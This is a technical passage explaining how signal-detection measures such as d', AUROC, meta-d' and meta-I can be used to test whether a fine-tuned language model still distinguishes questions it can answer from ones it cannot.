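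Hautus's remedy is to ask observers for graded ratings instead of a plain yes or no. For language models, the equivalent is a confidence signal, which is available for every question whether or not the model declines. A tester could also prompt the model to decline more often, to move the rates away from zero, but the prompt may change how well the model discriminates. If the prompt has no effect, the tester needs a confidence signal or the model's internal states.

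### When the curves have different widths

The formulas assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. If they aren't, d' changes when the threshold moves, even though the curves don't. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal widths particularly doubtful, and one pair of rates is not enough to test it.

Suppose the original model's unknown curve is only 0.6 times as wide as its known curve. With the same rates as before, 0.70 and 0.20, the formula still gives a d' of 1.37. Now the threshold rises until the model declines 35% of unknown questions, like models A and B. The calculation, in units of the known curve's width, is:

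- The threshold starts 0.842 above the known center, and the unknown center is 0.6 × 0.524 = 0.315 above the threshold, or 1.156 above the known center.
- To decline 35% of unknown questions, the threshold must be 0.6 × 0.385 = 0.231 above the unknown center, or 1.387 above the known center.
- At that threshold the model declines 8.3% of known questions, so d' = z(0.35) − z(0.083) = 1.00.

By the formula, the model has lost about a quarter of its discrimination, although only the threshold has moved. If the unknown curve were wider than the known one, a rising threshold would instead make d' appear to grow, which could hide a real loss.

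Cacioli's measurements suggest that the unknown curve is more likely to be the narrower one. Cacioli used the average probability a model gave to the words of its answer as the evidence, and compared right and wrong answers for two instruction-tuned models and one base model. The curve for wrong answers was 0.52 to 0.84 times as wide as the curve for right ones, and the difference was greater in the instruction-tuned models. The evidence that leads a model to decline may be distributed differently from answer probability. If the distributions are similar, a pure threshold shift after SFT will tend to look like a partial loss of discrimination.

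Experiments that deliberately move the threshold sometimes change d' as well. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 simple two-way judgments, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, and warned in some prompts that one answer was risky. The models mostly shifted away from the risky answer. d' showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons, but changed by 13% to 41% in the other four. Unequal widths could explain those four cases, or the warning could have changed how carefully the model did the task.

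Model B's diagnosis doesn't depend on the widths. Its false-alarm rate stayed at 0.20 while its hit rate halved. No threshold on the original curves could produce both rates, so unless the change is due to sampling error, the curves must have changed. Model A's diagnosis is less certain, because both of its rates fell, and its unchanged d' shows intact discrimination only if the widths are equal. Estimating the ratio of the widths requires hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds. Plotted as z-scores, these rates form a line whose slope is that ratio.

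### An application to AI agents

*AgentAbstain*, published in July 2026, applied the formulas to 17 models that carry out tasks with software tools. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, and the model should complete one task in each pair. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that means the model should refuse or ask for clarification. Either response counts as declining in the formulas.

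The models' d' ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o (95% CI 0.76 to 1.23) to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% CI 1.81 to 2.38). These intervals don't overlap, so the models differed in more than their threshold for acting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar discrimination, with d' values of 1.78 and 1.73, but very different thresholds, with c values of 0.47 and 0.01.

The change from DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro looks like a nearly pure threshold shift. Between the two releases, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 (confidence interval for the rise: 0.14 to 0.41), while d' barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32. These values correspond to a fall in the hit rate from about 56% to 46% and in the false-alarm rate from about 13% to 8%. Both rates also fell for model A. *AgentAbstain* suggests training that rewards action as the cause, but the comparison can't confirm this because the two releases may differ in many other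 ways. The comparison also assumes equal widths.

The researchers also reran V4 Pro with one sentence added to its instructions, allowing it to ask a question or decline if something was unclear. This lowered c from 0.76 to 0.38, below V3.2's value, and left d' at 1.35. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar effect with safety instructions. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusal prompts. Average d' varied less consistently between types of prompt.

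A longer instruction listed what V4 Pro should check before acting, such as whether the request was consistent and the tools were sufficient. This left c at 0.40, about the same as with the single sentence, but raised d' to 1.80. The hit rate rose from about 62% to 69%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 14.5% to 9.5%. A threshold shift would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the longer instruction must have improved discrimination.

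## Measuring discrimination with a graded confidence signal

A confidence signal places every question on a scale, whereas the model's decision to answer or decline shows only which side of the threshold a question fell on. The tester can then try any cutoff and count how many right and wrong answers fall below it, even if the model never declines. The model must answer every question, so the original checkpoint may need an instruction to do so, because a reply of "I don't know" can be highly probable and would then look like a confident answer.

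### Building an ROC curve

Suppose a fine-tuned model never declines and gets five of ten questions right. Here are its answers in order of confidence:

| Confidence | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |

The tester imagines withholding every answer below some cutoff, as if the model had declined. Withholding a wrong answer is a hit, and withholding a right one is a false alarm. As the cutoff rises, both rates go from 0 to 1:

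- Just above 0.55, the tester withholds three of the five wrong answers and no right ones, so the hit rate is 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 0.
- Just above 0.71, the rates are 0.8 and 0.2.
- Just above 0.90, the tester withholds every wrong answer but also three of the five right ones, so the rates are 1.0 and 0.6.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve for a perfect signal reaches a hit rate of 1 before the first false alarm, while the curve for a useless signal follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

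The AUROC is the area under this curve. The easiest way to compute it is to compare each right answer with each wrong one and find the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, counting a tie as half. There are 25 pairs here. The confidence of the right answer at 0.62 is higher than that of three wrong answers, those at 0.80 and 0.86 are higher than four each, and those at 0.94 and 0.97 are higher than all five. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84.

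The AUROC depends only on how the confidence values rank the answers. If further training halved each value's distance from 1, 0.35 would become 0.675, but the ranking would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.84. A rule that withholds answers below 0.6 would have withheld three wrong answers before this training and would withhold none after it. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 would withhold the same answers as before.

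Ten questions are far too few for a real test. The standard error of this AUROC is about 0.13, compared with about 0.013 for 500 right and 500 wrong answers.

If the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the AUROC is the share of a standard normal curve below d'/√2. That gives 0.83 for the original model and model A, and 0.63 for model B, as long as the confidence signal reflects the same evidence as the models' decisions to decline. If model A never declined, its AUROC would still be 0.83.

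### Accuracy and coverage

The AUROC averages over all cutoffs, but a working system uses only one. An accuracy-coverage curve plots the accuracy of the model's answers against coverage, the share of questions it answers. In the ten-question example, accuracy is 50% at full coverage and 80% if the model gives only its five most confident answers. If it gives only the top three, accuracy falls to 67%, because the answer with confidence 0.90 is wrong.

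Confident errors like this one can make a signal useless in safety-critical settings. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the error rate of a small model, Ministral 8B, at or below 15% on biomedical questions. When they used signals based only on how widely the model spread its probability, they had to withhold nearly every answer to meet that limit.

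These curves also depend on how much a model knows. Cacioli kept the more confident half of each model's answers to trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Gemma gained less partly because it had less room to improve. A perfect signal would have added 37.3 points to its accuracy and 47.8 to Llama's. So if fine-tuning changes accuracy, a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean worse discrimination.

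### The available signals

| Signal | How to obtain it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Average the log-probabilities of the words in the answer | Word probabilities |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True" | A second prompt and word probabilities |
| P(IK), for "I know" | Ask the model whether it knows the answer, or train a classifier to predict this from its internal states | Word probabilities, or internal states and labeled questions |
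| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | Only the reply |
| Agreement between samples | Ask the question several times and group the answers by meaning | Repeated answers and a way to match meanings |
| Probability of "I don't know" | Read the probability of a fixed declining reply | Word probabilities |

**Answer probability.** Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities would penalize long answers, so testers average their logarithms over the answer's L tokens:

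confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the average is −0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6 per token.

This average reflects how natural the wording is to the model as well as whether the answer is right. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli computed it for approved correct answers and for wrong answers that the model had written itself. In most cases the correct answers scored lower. When Cacioli used randomly chosen wrong answers instead, the correct ones scored much higher. The models had information about which answers were right, but they also gave higher scores to their own phrasing.

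Fine-tuning teaches a model new phrasing, and *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that it tends to raise this average whether or not the answers improve. The AUROC wouldn't change if the average rose equally for every answer, but a larger rise for answers to questions that resemble the training data could reorder the answers and change the AUROC, even if the model's self-knowledge stayed the same.

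**P(True)** fixes the wording of the reply, but a model may be inclined to call anything true. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested P(True) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model called 89.7% of its answers true, although only 41.9% were correct. The AUROC was 0.427 on TruthfulQA, which is worse than chance, and 0.608 on school math problems. Fine-tuning on short factual answers could make a model worse at true-or-false questions, which would lower the AUROC without any loss of self-knowledge.

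**P(IK)** is estimated from the question alone, before the model answers. It can be high because the subject is familiar, even when the model doesn't know the specific fact. If the tester gets it by asking the model, fine-tuning can distort it in the same way as P(True). A classifier trained on the original model's internal states may fail on the fine-tuned model simply because fine-tuning has changed those states.

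**Stated confidence** can be used even with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its total, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini rated its confidence 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

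The AUROC was still between 0.74 and 0.88, so confidence ratings can be informative even when they are only a few round numbers. Every model did better with a scale from 0 to 20, as judged by a measure based on meta-d'. An unusual scale from 3 to 38 worked badly, and up to 21.2% of a model's ratings fell well outside the range.

Coarser ratings alone can lower the AUROC. If the model in the ten-question example had rated its five least confident answers 70 and the other five 95, the ties would have lowered its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.80. If fine-tuning made it rate every answer 95, the AUROC would be 0.5, even if its answer probabilities still ranked the answers as well as before.

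**Agreement between samples.** A model's samples can all agree on a wrong answer, especially if the error is a common misconception. Agreement also depends on answer length. When Liu raised the limit from 40 to 200 tokens, the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8%. Fine-tuning that shortens answers could therefore make a model look more certain without changing its knowledge.

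**Probability of "I don't know".** A model that never declines might still assign "I don't know" a probability of 0.002 on unknown questions and 0.0001 on known ones. Ten sampled answers would almost never reveal the difference, but the token probabilities would. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) similarly defines a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of getting it wrong.

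SFT without examples of declining tends to lower the probability of "I don't know". If that probability falls by the same factor on every question, the AUROC stays the same. But the model might also switch to "I'm not sure" on some questions, which would distort the signal. This signal is so close to the model's behavior that comparing it with answer probability is useful. If only answer probability still separates known from unknown questions, the model's outputs still contain evidence of ignorance, but that evidence no longer affects whether it declines.

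### Testing whether the curves are equally wide

A graded signal also gives hit and false-alarm rates at many cutoffs, which a tester needs to check the equal-width assumption behind d'. The tester converts each rate to a z-score and plots z(H) against z(F) to get the z-ROC. If the known and unknown curves are both bell-shaped, the points form a straight line whose slope is the width of the known curve divided by the width of the unknown one.

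In the earlier example of unequal widths, the unknown curve was 0.6 times as wide as the known one, so the slope is 1/0.6, or 1.67. Raising the threshold alone lowered d' from 1.37 to 1.00.

The index d_a corrects for this by using the slope s:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

At the original threshold, where H was 0.70 and F was 0.20, the first factor is 0.73 and the second is 0.524 + 1.67 × 0.842 = 1.93, so d_a is 1.40. At the higher threshold, d_a is also 1.40. When the slope is 1, d_a equals d'.

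Cacioli counts a confident right answer as a hit, which turns the slope upside down: it is the width of the wrong-answer curve divided by the width of the right-answer curve. The corrected results from July 2026, using answer probability on TriviaQA questions, were:

| Model | AUROC | Slope | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.847 | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.833 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
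| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.792 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.760 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The points lay very close to straight lines, which supports the assumption of bell-shaped curves. Wrong answers had the narrower curve in Mistral and the wider one in Llama-3-8B-Base, while Gemma's two curves were about equally wide.

Cacioli's March 2026 study suggested that wrong answers generally have the narrower curve, but the July results show that this depends on the model.

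The corrected grading explains little of the difference. Even before the correction, the later analysis gave Llama-3-8B-Base a slope of 1.18, compared with 0.78 in March, for the same answers. The March study sorted confidence into 20 ranges of equal width, while the later one used eight groups with equal numbers of answers. This difference in grouping probably accounts for most of the change in slope. It is therefore safer to compute the AUROC from the ungrouped values and, if the slope is needed, to group both checkpoints' values by the same method.

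### How the choice of signal changes the verdict

Liu asked Qwen3-14B each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers were similar enough to fall into one group. Agreement on these questions was therefore the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC was 0.500. Token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. A tester who used only agreement would have concluded that the model had no information about which of these answers were wrong.

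An AUROC of 0.603 is still weak. Token entropy did better on school math problems, at 0.724, but response length alone reached 0.849 there. A signal can predict errors well just by tracking how hard a question is.

Liu attributes the similar answers to alignment, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a subset of 200 questions, all ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions with the assistant version of Qwen3-14B and 1.0% with the base model. In a separate series of Mistral-based models, this rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT, then to 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. SFT therefore contributed little in that series, though training on a narrow set of answers might have a larger effect. Liu advises against relying on agreement between answers if more than 5% of questions produce only one group.

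The best signal also varies between models. Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement between sampled answers, with a classifier trained on internal states. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813), but the classifier did better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844). Many of Qwen's answers, including wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of zero. The two signals were only moderately correlated, and combining them usually worked better than semantic entropy alone.

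Fine-tuning can improve discrimination by one confidence signal while worsening it for another. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, fine-tuning Flan-T5, a small model, raised the AUROC of answer probability from 0.545 to 0.610, while the AUROC of a signal based on differences between repeated outputs fell from 0.920 to 0.512.

### Why temperature is a poor way to move the threshold

Temperature might seem a convenient way to move a model's threshold without affecting its discrimination. The model gives each possible token a raw score x, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

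pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/T) / Σ exp(xⱼ/T)

If one token scores 1 point higher than another, it is 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, 2.7 times at 1 and 1.6 times at 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change the scores. Psychologists do something similar when they change the reward for a correct report, which moves people's threshold but not their discrimination.

In the March study, Cacioli tested this analogy with three models, two question sets and seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, using 168,000 answers in total. As expected, the criterion became steadily stricter as temperature rose, making the models less biased towards confidence. But the AUROC, which should have stayed the same, rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and question set. Accuracy fell, from 59.2% to 33.6% for Llama-3-8B-Base on TriviaQA.

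The analogy fails because temperature also changes the answer. A radar operator offered a new reward still looks at the same blip, but a model at a higher temperature may give a different answer. Some of the new answers will be wrong and made of improbable tokens, which probably makes them easier to separate from right answers. The higher AUROC therefore doesn't mean that the model has become better at recognizing when it doesn't know the answer.

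Cacioli's July analysis found a smaller effect. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy again fell, but the amount of information that confidence carried about correctness hardly changed for three of the four models and changed substantially only for Llama-3-8B-Base. A tester therefore can't assume that a new model will behave like those three.

Changing the prompt can also affect discrimination. In the March study, a prompt that encouraged caution made two models decline 8% to 11% of questions, but it moved the criterion only slightly and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. A cleaner method is to generate each answer once, record its confidence and then vary the cutoff, as in the ten-question example, so that the answers stay the same at every cutoff. Both checkpoints should use the same temperature.

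### Choosing signals in advance

A tester should use at least two different kinds of signal and choose them before seeing any results. Answer probability and token entropy both come from the same token probabilities, so they don't count as different kinds. Answer probability and agreement between samples make a better pair. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, stated confidence and agreement are the practical choice.

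Choosing the signal in advance matters because, with enough signals, at least one is likely to appear to fall by chance. With six independent signals, each with a 5% chance of appearing to fall through sampling error, this would happen 26% of the time. The tester should also fix the prompts, temperature and method of grouping answers beforehand.

A fall in one signal does not show that the model has lost discrimination. If the AUROC of stated confidence drops from 0.83 to 0.63 but that of answer probability stays at 0.83, answer probability still separates right answers from wrong ones, and the problem is in how the model states its confidence. If both signals fall, a loss of discrimination is more likely, but the model's internal states may still separate known from unknown questions.

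## Using meta-d', and knowing when it does not apply

The AUROC of a model's confidence may fall after SFT even if the model's self-knowledge is intact. A model that has forgotten facts guesses more often, and the evidence behind its answers limits how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones.

The effect of d' on AUROC is large. An ideal observer's confidence uses all the evidence behind its choice. When such an observer chooses between two equally likely options with a d' of 2, it is right 84% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.80. With a d' of 1, it is right 69% of the time and the AUROC falls to 0.66, even though its confidence still uses all the evidence.

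Applying the ordinary d' formula to confidence ratings doesn't separate discrimination from threshold placement. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, tried this on an ideal observer with a d' of 1, counting a confident right answer as a hit and a confident wrong one as a false alarm. The result was 0.40 with one reasonable set of thresholds and 0.95 with another. The formula assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong ones each form a bell curve, which they don't in a two-choice task.

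### How meta-d' works

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d' in 2012 to solve this problem. It applies to tasks with two possible states of the world and two possible answers. Suppose every question offers two options, and the right one is equally often first and second. The model behind meta-d' then has three parts:

- Each question produces some evidence for the second option. Over many questions, this evidence forms a bell curve with its center at d'/2 when the second option is right and at −d'/2 when the first is right. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.
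- The observer picks the second option if the evidence is above a criterion and the first if it is below. An unbiased observer has its criterion at 0.
- The observer is highly confident if the evidence lies more than a distance k from the criterion, on either side.

The answer and the confidence therefore come from the same evidence. For an unbiased observer, d' and k determine how often it is highly confident:

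share of right answers with high confidence = Φ(d'/2 − k) / Φ(d'/2)

share of wrong answers with high confidence = Φ(−d'/2 − k) / Φ(−d'/2)

Φ is the inverse of z: it gives the share of the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. With a d' of 1.5 and k at 1, the observer is highly confident on 51.9% of its right answers (0.401/0.773) and 17.7% of its wrong ones (0.040/0.227).

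To get meta-d', the tester runs this calculation backwards to find the d' and k that would give an ideal observer the observed shares. Suppose a fine-tuned model still chooses with a d' of 1.5 but is highly confident on 51.9% of its right answers and 30.4% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce those shares with a d' of about 0.9 and a k of about 0.84, so the model's meta-d' is about 0.9. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', or about 0.6 here.

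### Reading the result

The same original model could change in other ways:

| | Right answers | Highly confident when right | Highly confident when wrong | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3% | 51.9% | 17.7% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Lower confidence cut (k = 0.5) | 77.3% | 77.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Less informative confidence | 77.3% | 51.9% | 30.4% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
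| Less knowledge | 67.4% | 51.9% | 30.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The last two rows have identical confidence data, so any score based only on confidence and correctness rates, such as AUROC, would be the same for both. But the model with less knowledge still uses all the evidence it has; it just has less evidence about these questions than before. The model with less informative confidence chooses as well as before, but its ratings reflect only part of the evidence behind its choices. We can't tell from the M-ratio whether the rest of that evidence is missing from the model's internal states or is present but doesn't affect the rating.

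With the lower confidence threshold, far more of the model's wrong answers count as high confidence, but meta-d' stays at 1.5 because only the threshold has changed.

The M-ratio can also exceed 1. Barrett and colleagues simulated observers who gathered more evidence between answering and rating their confidence, and meta-d' was higher than d'. A language model could produce the same result if it picks an option immediately and then writes out some reasoning before rating its confidence.

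### Fitting meta-d' to data

Real ratings usually have more than two levels, and real models often favor one option. With four confidence levels, the tester counts how often each combination of right option, chosen option and confidence level occurs, which gives 16 counts. Maximum-likelihood fitting then searches for the meta-d' and confidence cuts that make these counts most probable, by maximizing

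log L = Σ n × log P(confidence level | right option, chosen option)

Here n is the count for each combination, and P is the probability that the ideal observer would give that rating. The fit holds the ratio of the criterion to d' at the value measured from the choices. Without this constraint, a response bias in the model, such as one toward the first option, could distort the estimate.

Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, points out that fits of this kind need a lot of data and return a single number with no measure of its uncertainty. They also need a correction when some counts are zero. Fleming instead uses a hierarchical Bayesian fit, which returns a range of plausible values. It treats each participant's M-ratio as a draw from a group distribution, so data from the whole group improve the estimates for participants with few ratings. The range is useful in any case, but a comparison of two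 checkpoints has no group of participants, so pooling helps little unless the tester has several training runs or several subjects to combine.

Barrett and colleagues tested meta-d' on simulated observers whose confidence used a weaker, noisier copy of the evidence behind their choices. Meta-d' fell below d', as it should, and changed little when they moved the thresholds. It became unstable when any rate in the calculation came close to 0 or 1, and they suggest using it only when all the rates lie between 5% and 95%. A fine-tuned model that reports 95% confidence in almost every answer falls outside these limits, unless a finer signal such as answer probability can replace its ratings.

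### M-ratios of three commercial models

Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios on three tasks with two possible answers. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others.

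| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | d' | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| | M-ratio | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | d' | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| | M-ratio | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | d' | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | M-ratio | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

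All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1, so every model's ratings left out some of the evidence behind its choices. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words because the second task was much harder for it, while its M-ratio hardly changed. Without the correction, that drop could be mistaken for a collapse of self-knowledge. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d' had a rank correlation of 0.9.

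Difficulty explains only part of the fall, however. An unbiased observer with DeepSeek's meta-d' of 0.89 and a fine-grained confidence scale would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Servajean and Servajean report that the models used the full five-point scale only in the sentiment task, and the resulting ties in confidence probably account for much of the remaining gap.

AUROC and M-ratio can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

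### How far to trust the M-ratio

In the most thorough test of these measures, *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures on six large human datasets from two-choice experiments. To check that they measured what they should, Rahnev altered a small share of the trials, lowering confidence ratings by one point for right answers and raising them by one point for wrong answers. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, altering 2% of the trials lowered the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98.

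Rahnev then tested whether the measures changed with factors that should not affect them. Meta-d' rose by 2.47 standard deviations and AUROC by 2.29 from the hardest to the easiest version of a task, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. Recoding the ratings to make people look more confident raised the M-ratio by 0.27 standard deviations. A preference for one answer had no significant effect on any measure, but only ten people took part in that experiment.

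*Measuring metacognitive performance* also reports that the M-ratio (meta-d'/d') depends weakly on task performance. The difference meta-d' − d' depended on performance much more heavily, so the ratio is the better choice.

If models behave like people in this respect, SFT that makes a model more confident will slightly raise its M-ratio, and SFT that makes it more accurate will slightly lower it. Either effect could explain a change of a few hundredths, but probably not a fall from 1.0 to 0.6.

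Rahnev also found that people's M-ratios varied a lot from day to day. Even with 400 trials per day, the agreement between days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. This is a serious problem for ranking people by self-knowledge, but it matters less for comparing two checkpoints on the same questions, and a tester can ask a model thousands of questions.

A low d' is a bigger problem, because the M-ratio then divides one small, uncertain number by another. With 1,000 two-option questions and two confidence levels, the standard error of the M-ratio is about 0.1 when d' is 1.5 and about 0.5 when d' is 0.3. At the lower d', an M-ratio of 0.6 would be compatible with nearly any conclusion. If SFT has left a model close to guessing, the tester can report the fall in d' but shouldn't interpret the M-ratio.

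### Why open-ended questions do not fit

Meta-d' analysis needs a choice between two options, which gives d', and a confidence rating, which gives meta-d'. When a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" in its own words, it makes no such choice. The tester knows only whether each answer was right and how confident the model was, which isn't enough to measure d' and meta-d' separately.

An early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* forced open-ended answers into this format. Cacioli sorted each model's answers into eight groups by probability. The fitting program requires a choice between two options, so Cacioli treated the four lower groups as if the model had chosen "wrong" and the four upper groups as if it had chosen "right", and used the levels within each half as confidence ratings.

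In this arrangement, d' and meta-d' both measure the distance between the same two curves, one of answer probabilities for wrong answers and one for right answers. The cut for d' is in the middle, and the cuts for meta-d' are on either side. If the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, d' and meta-d' must be equal, so the M-ratio is 1 however far apart the curves are. In the running example, the M-ratio would be 1.37/1.37 for model A and 0.46/0.46 for model B, so it would not show model B's lost discrimination.

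The early version gave M-ratios on trivia questions of 0.85 for Mistral, 0.98 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1.05 for both Llama-3-8B-Base and Gemma. Only Mistral's confidence interval excluded 1. Since Mistral also had the highest d', Cacioli concluded that it was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones but the worst at monitoring itself.

That version also argued that M-ratio was a better guide than AUROC for choosing a model. On the more confident half of their answers, Gemma was right 77.4% of the time and Mistral 70.7%. But Gemma was also more accurate across all answers, at 60.0% against 42.7%, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemma's confidence was more useful.

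Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios in the July 2026 version, which also corrected the scoring program. The M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the slope of the z-ROC, which measures the relative widths of the two curves. They had differed mainly because the curves had different shapes, and Mistral's two curves differed most in width.

Servajean and Servajean are less strict. They say testers can apply meta-d' to open-ended questions by relabeling the answers as "correct" or "incorrect", but warn that this may violate its assumptions. The result for model B is reason enough to avoid doing this when comparing checkpoints.

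### Turning facts into two-option questions

One way to keep using meta-d' is to rewrite each question so that it offers two answers. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes "Is the capital of Australia Canberra or Sydney?" The right answer comes first in half of the questions. Liu and colleagues describe earlier research that similarly converted multiple-choice questions into two-option questions.

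The choice of wrong option largely determines d'. Nearly any model would choose Canberra over Paris as Australia's capital, but choosing Canberra over Sydney is harder. Both checkpoints should therefore be tested on the same pairs. The wrong options also shouldn't all come from one checkpoint's mistakes, because that checkpoint would be unusually likely to choose them.

A true-or-false statement, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", also has two possible answers. Each fact should appear equally often in a true and a false version. As with P(True), models that call nearly everything true are a problem because their rates may lie outside the stable range. Servajean and Servajean add that the assumption of equally wide curves is safer for a direct choice between two alternatives than for a judgment of a single item.

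Both formats test something narrower than the original problem. A model that can't produce the name "Canberra" may still recognize it, so SFT could damage recall without changing d' on the two-option test. A model that knows none of the answers would still get about half of them right by guessing. The model also can't invent an answer or decline to give one. A stable M-ratio shows that the model's confidence still reflects the evidence behind its choices between given options, but this may not hold for answers in its own words.

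### Measuring information instead

The other way is to keep the open-ended questions and change the measure. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes meta-I, the mutual information between confidence and correctness. It is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

meta-I = h(a) − Σ P(c) × h(a_c)

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

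Here, a is the share of all answers that are right, P(c) is the share of answers at confidence level c, and a_c is the share of those answers that are right. The function h measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 when half the answers are right and 0 when all or none are.

Suppose the original model in the running example answers all 1,000 questions, getting 500 right, and has low confidence on the 450 it would otherwise have declined. Of these, 350 are wrong and 100 right, so h is 0.764. Of the other 550 answers, 400 are right, so h is 0.845. The weighted average is 0.809 bits, and meta-I is 1 − 0.809, or 0.19 bits.

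The same calculation gives 0.12 bits for model A and 0.02 for model B. Model A scores lower than the original even though its discrimination hasn't changed, because a single cut far from the middle loses more information. Dayan shows that meta-I generally rises with the number of confidence levels, as long as the extra levels are informative. If the tester recorded confidence in very fine steps, the original and model A would both score about 0.27 bits and model B about 0.04. The tester should therefore use several levels and put an equal number of answers in each, so that a shift in confidence alone doesn't change the grouping.

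Using more confidence levels also biases meta-I upward. Even if confidence were pure noise, some levels would by chance contain a higher share of right answers than others, and meta-I would be above zero. With eight levels and 100 answers, this bias averages about 0.05 bits, which is more than model B's real score. With 1,000 answers, it is about 0.005 bits.

Dayan corrects for this with permutations. The tester shuffles the confidence values among the answers, which breaks any real link between confidence and correctness, and recomputes meta-I. The average over perhaps 1,000 shuffles estimates the bias, which the tester subtracts from the original score. The shuffled results also show how large a score could arise by chance alone.

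Accuracy limits meta-I, because when a model is nearly always right, there is little uncertainty about correctness for confidence to remove. Dayan suggests two ways to adjust for this. The first divides meta-I by its value for an ideal observer with the same d', which again requires a two-choice task. The second, meta-I2r, divides meta-I by h(a), the uncertainty about correctness, to give the share of that uncertainty that confidence removes. Cacioli adopted meta-I2r in place of the M-ratio.

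The second adjustment doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. If the confidence curves for right and wrong answers lie close together and stay the same distance apart, meta-I2r is about 11% lower at 80% accuracy than at 50%. If SFT raised accuracy, a small fall in meta-I2r could therefore be an artifact of that increase.

Meta-I also doesn't depend on whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* notes that it doesn't require the confidence levels to be in any order. A model that was consistently more confident when wrong would score well, so the tester should check that accuracy rises with confidence.

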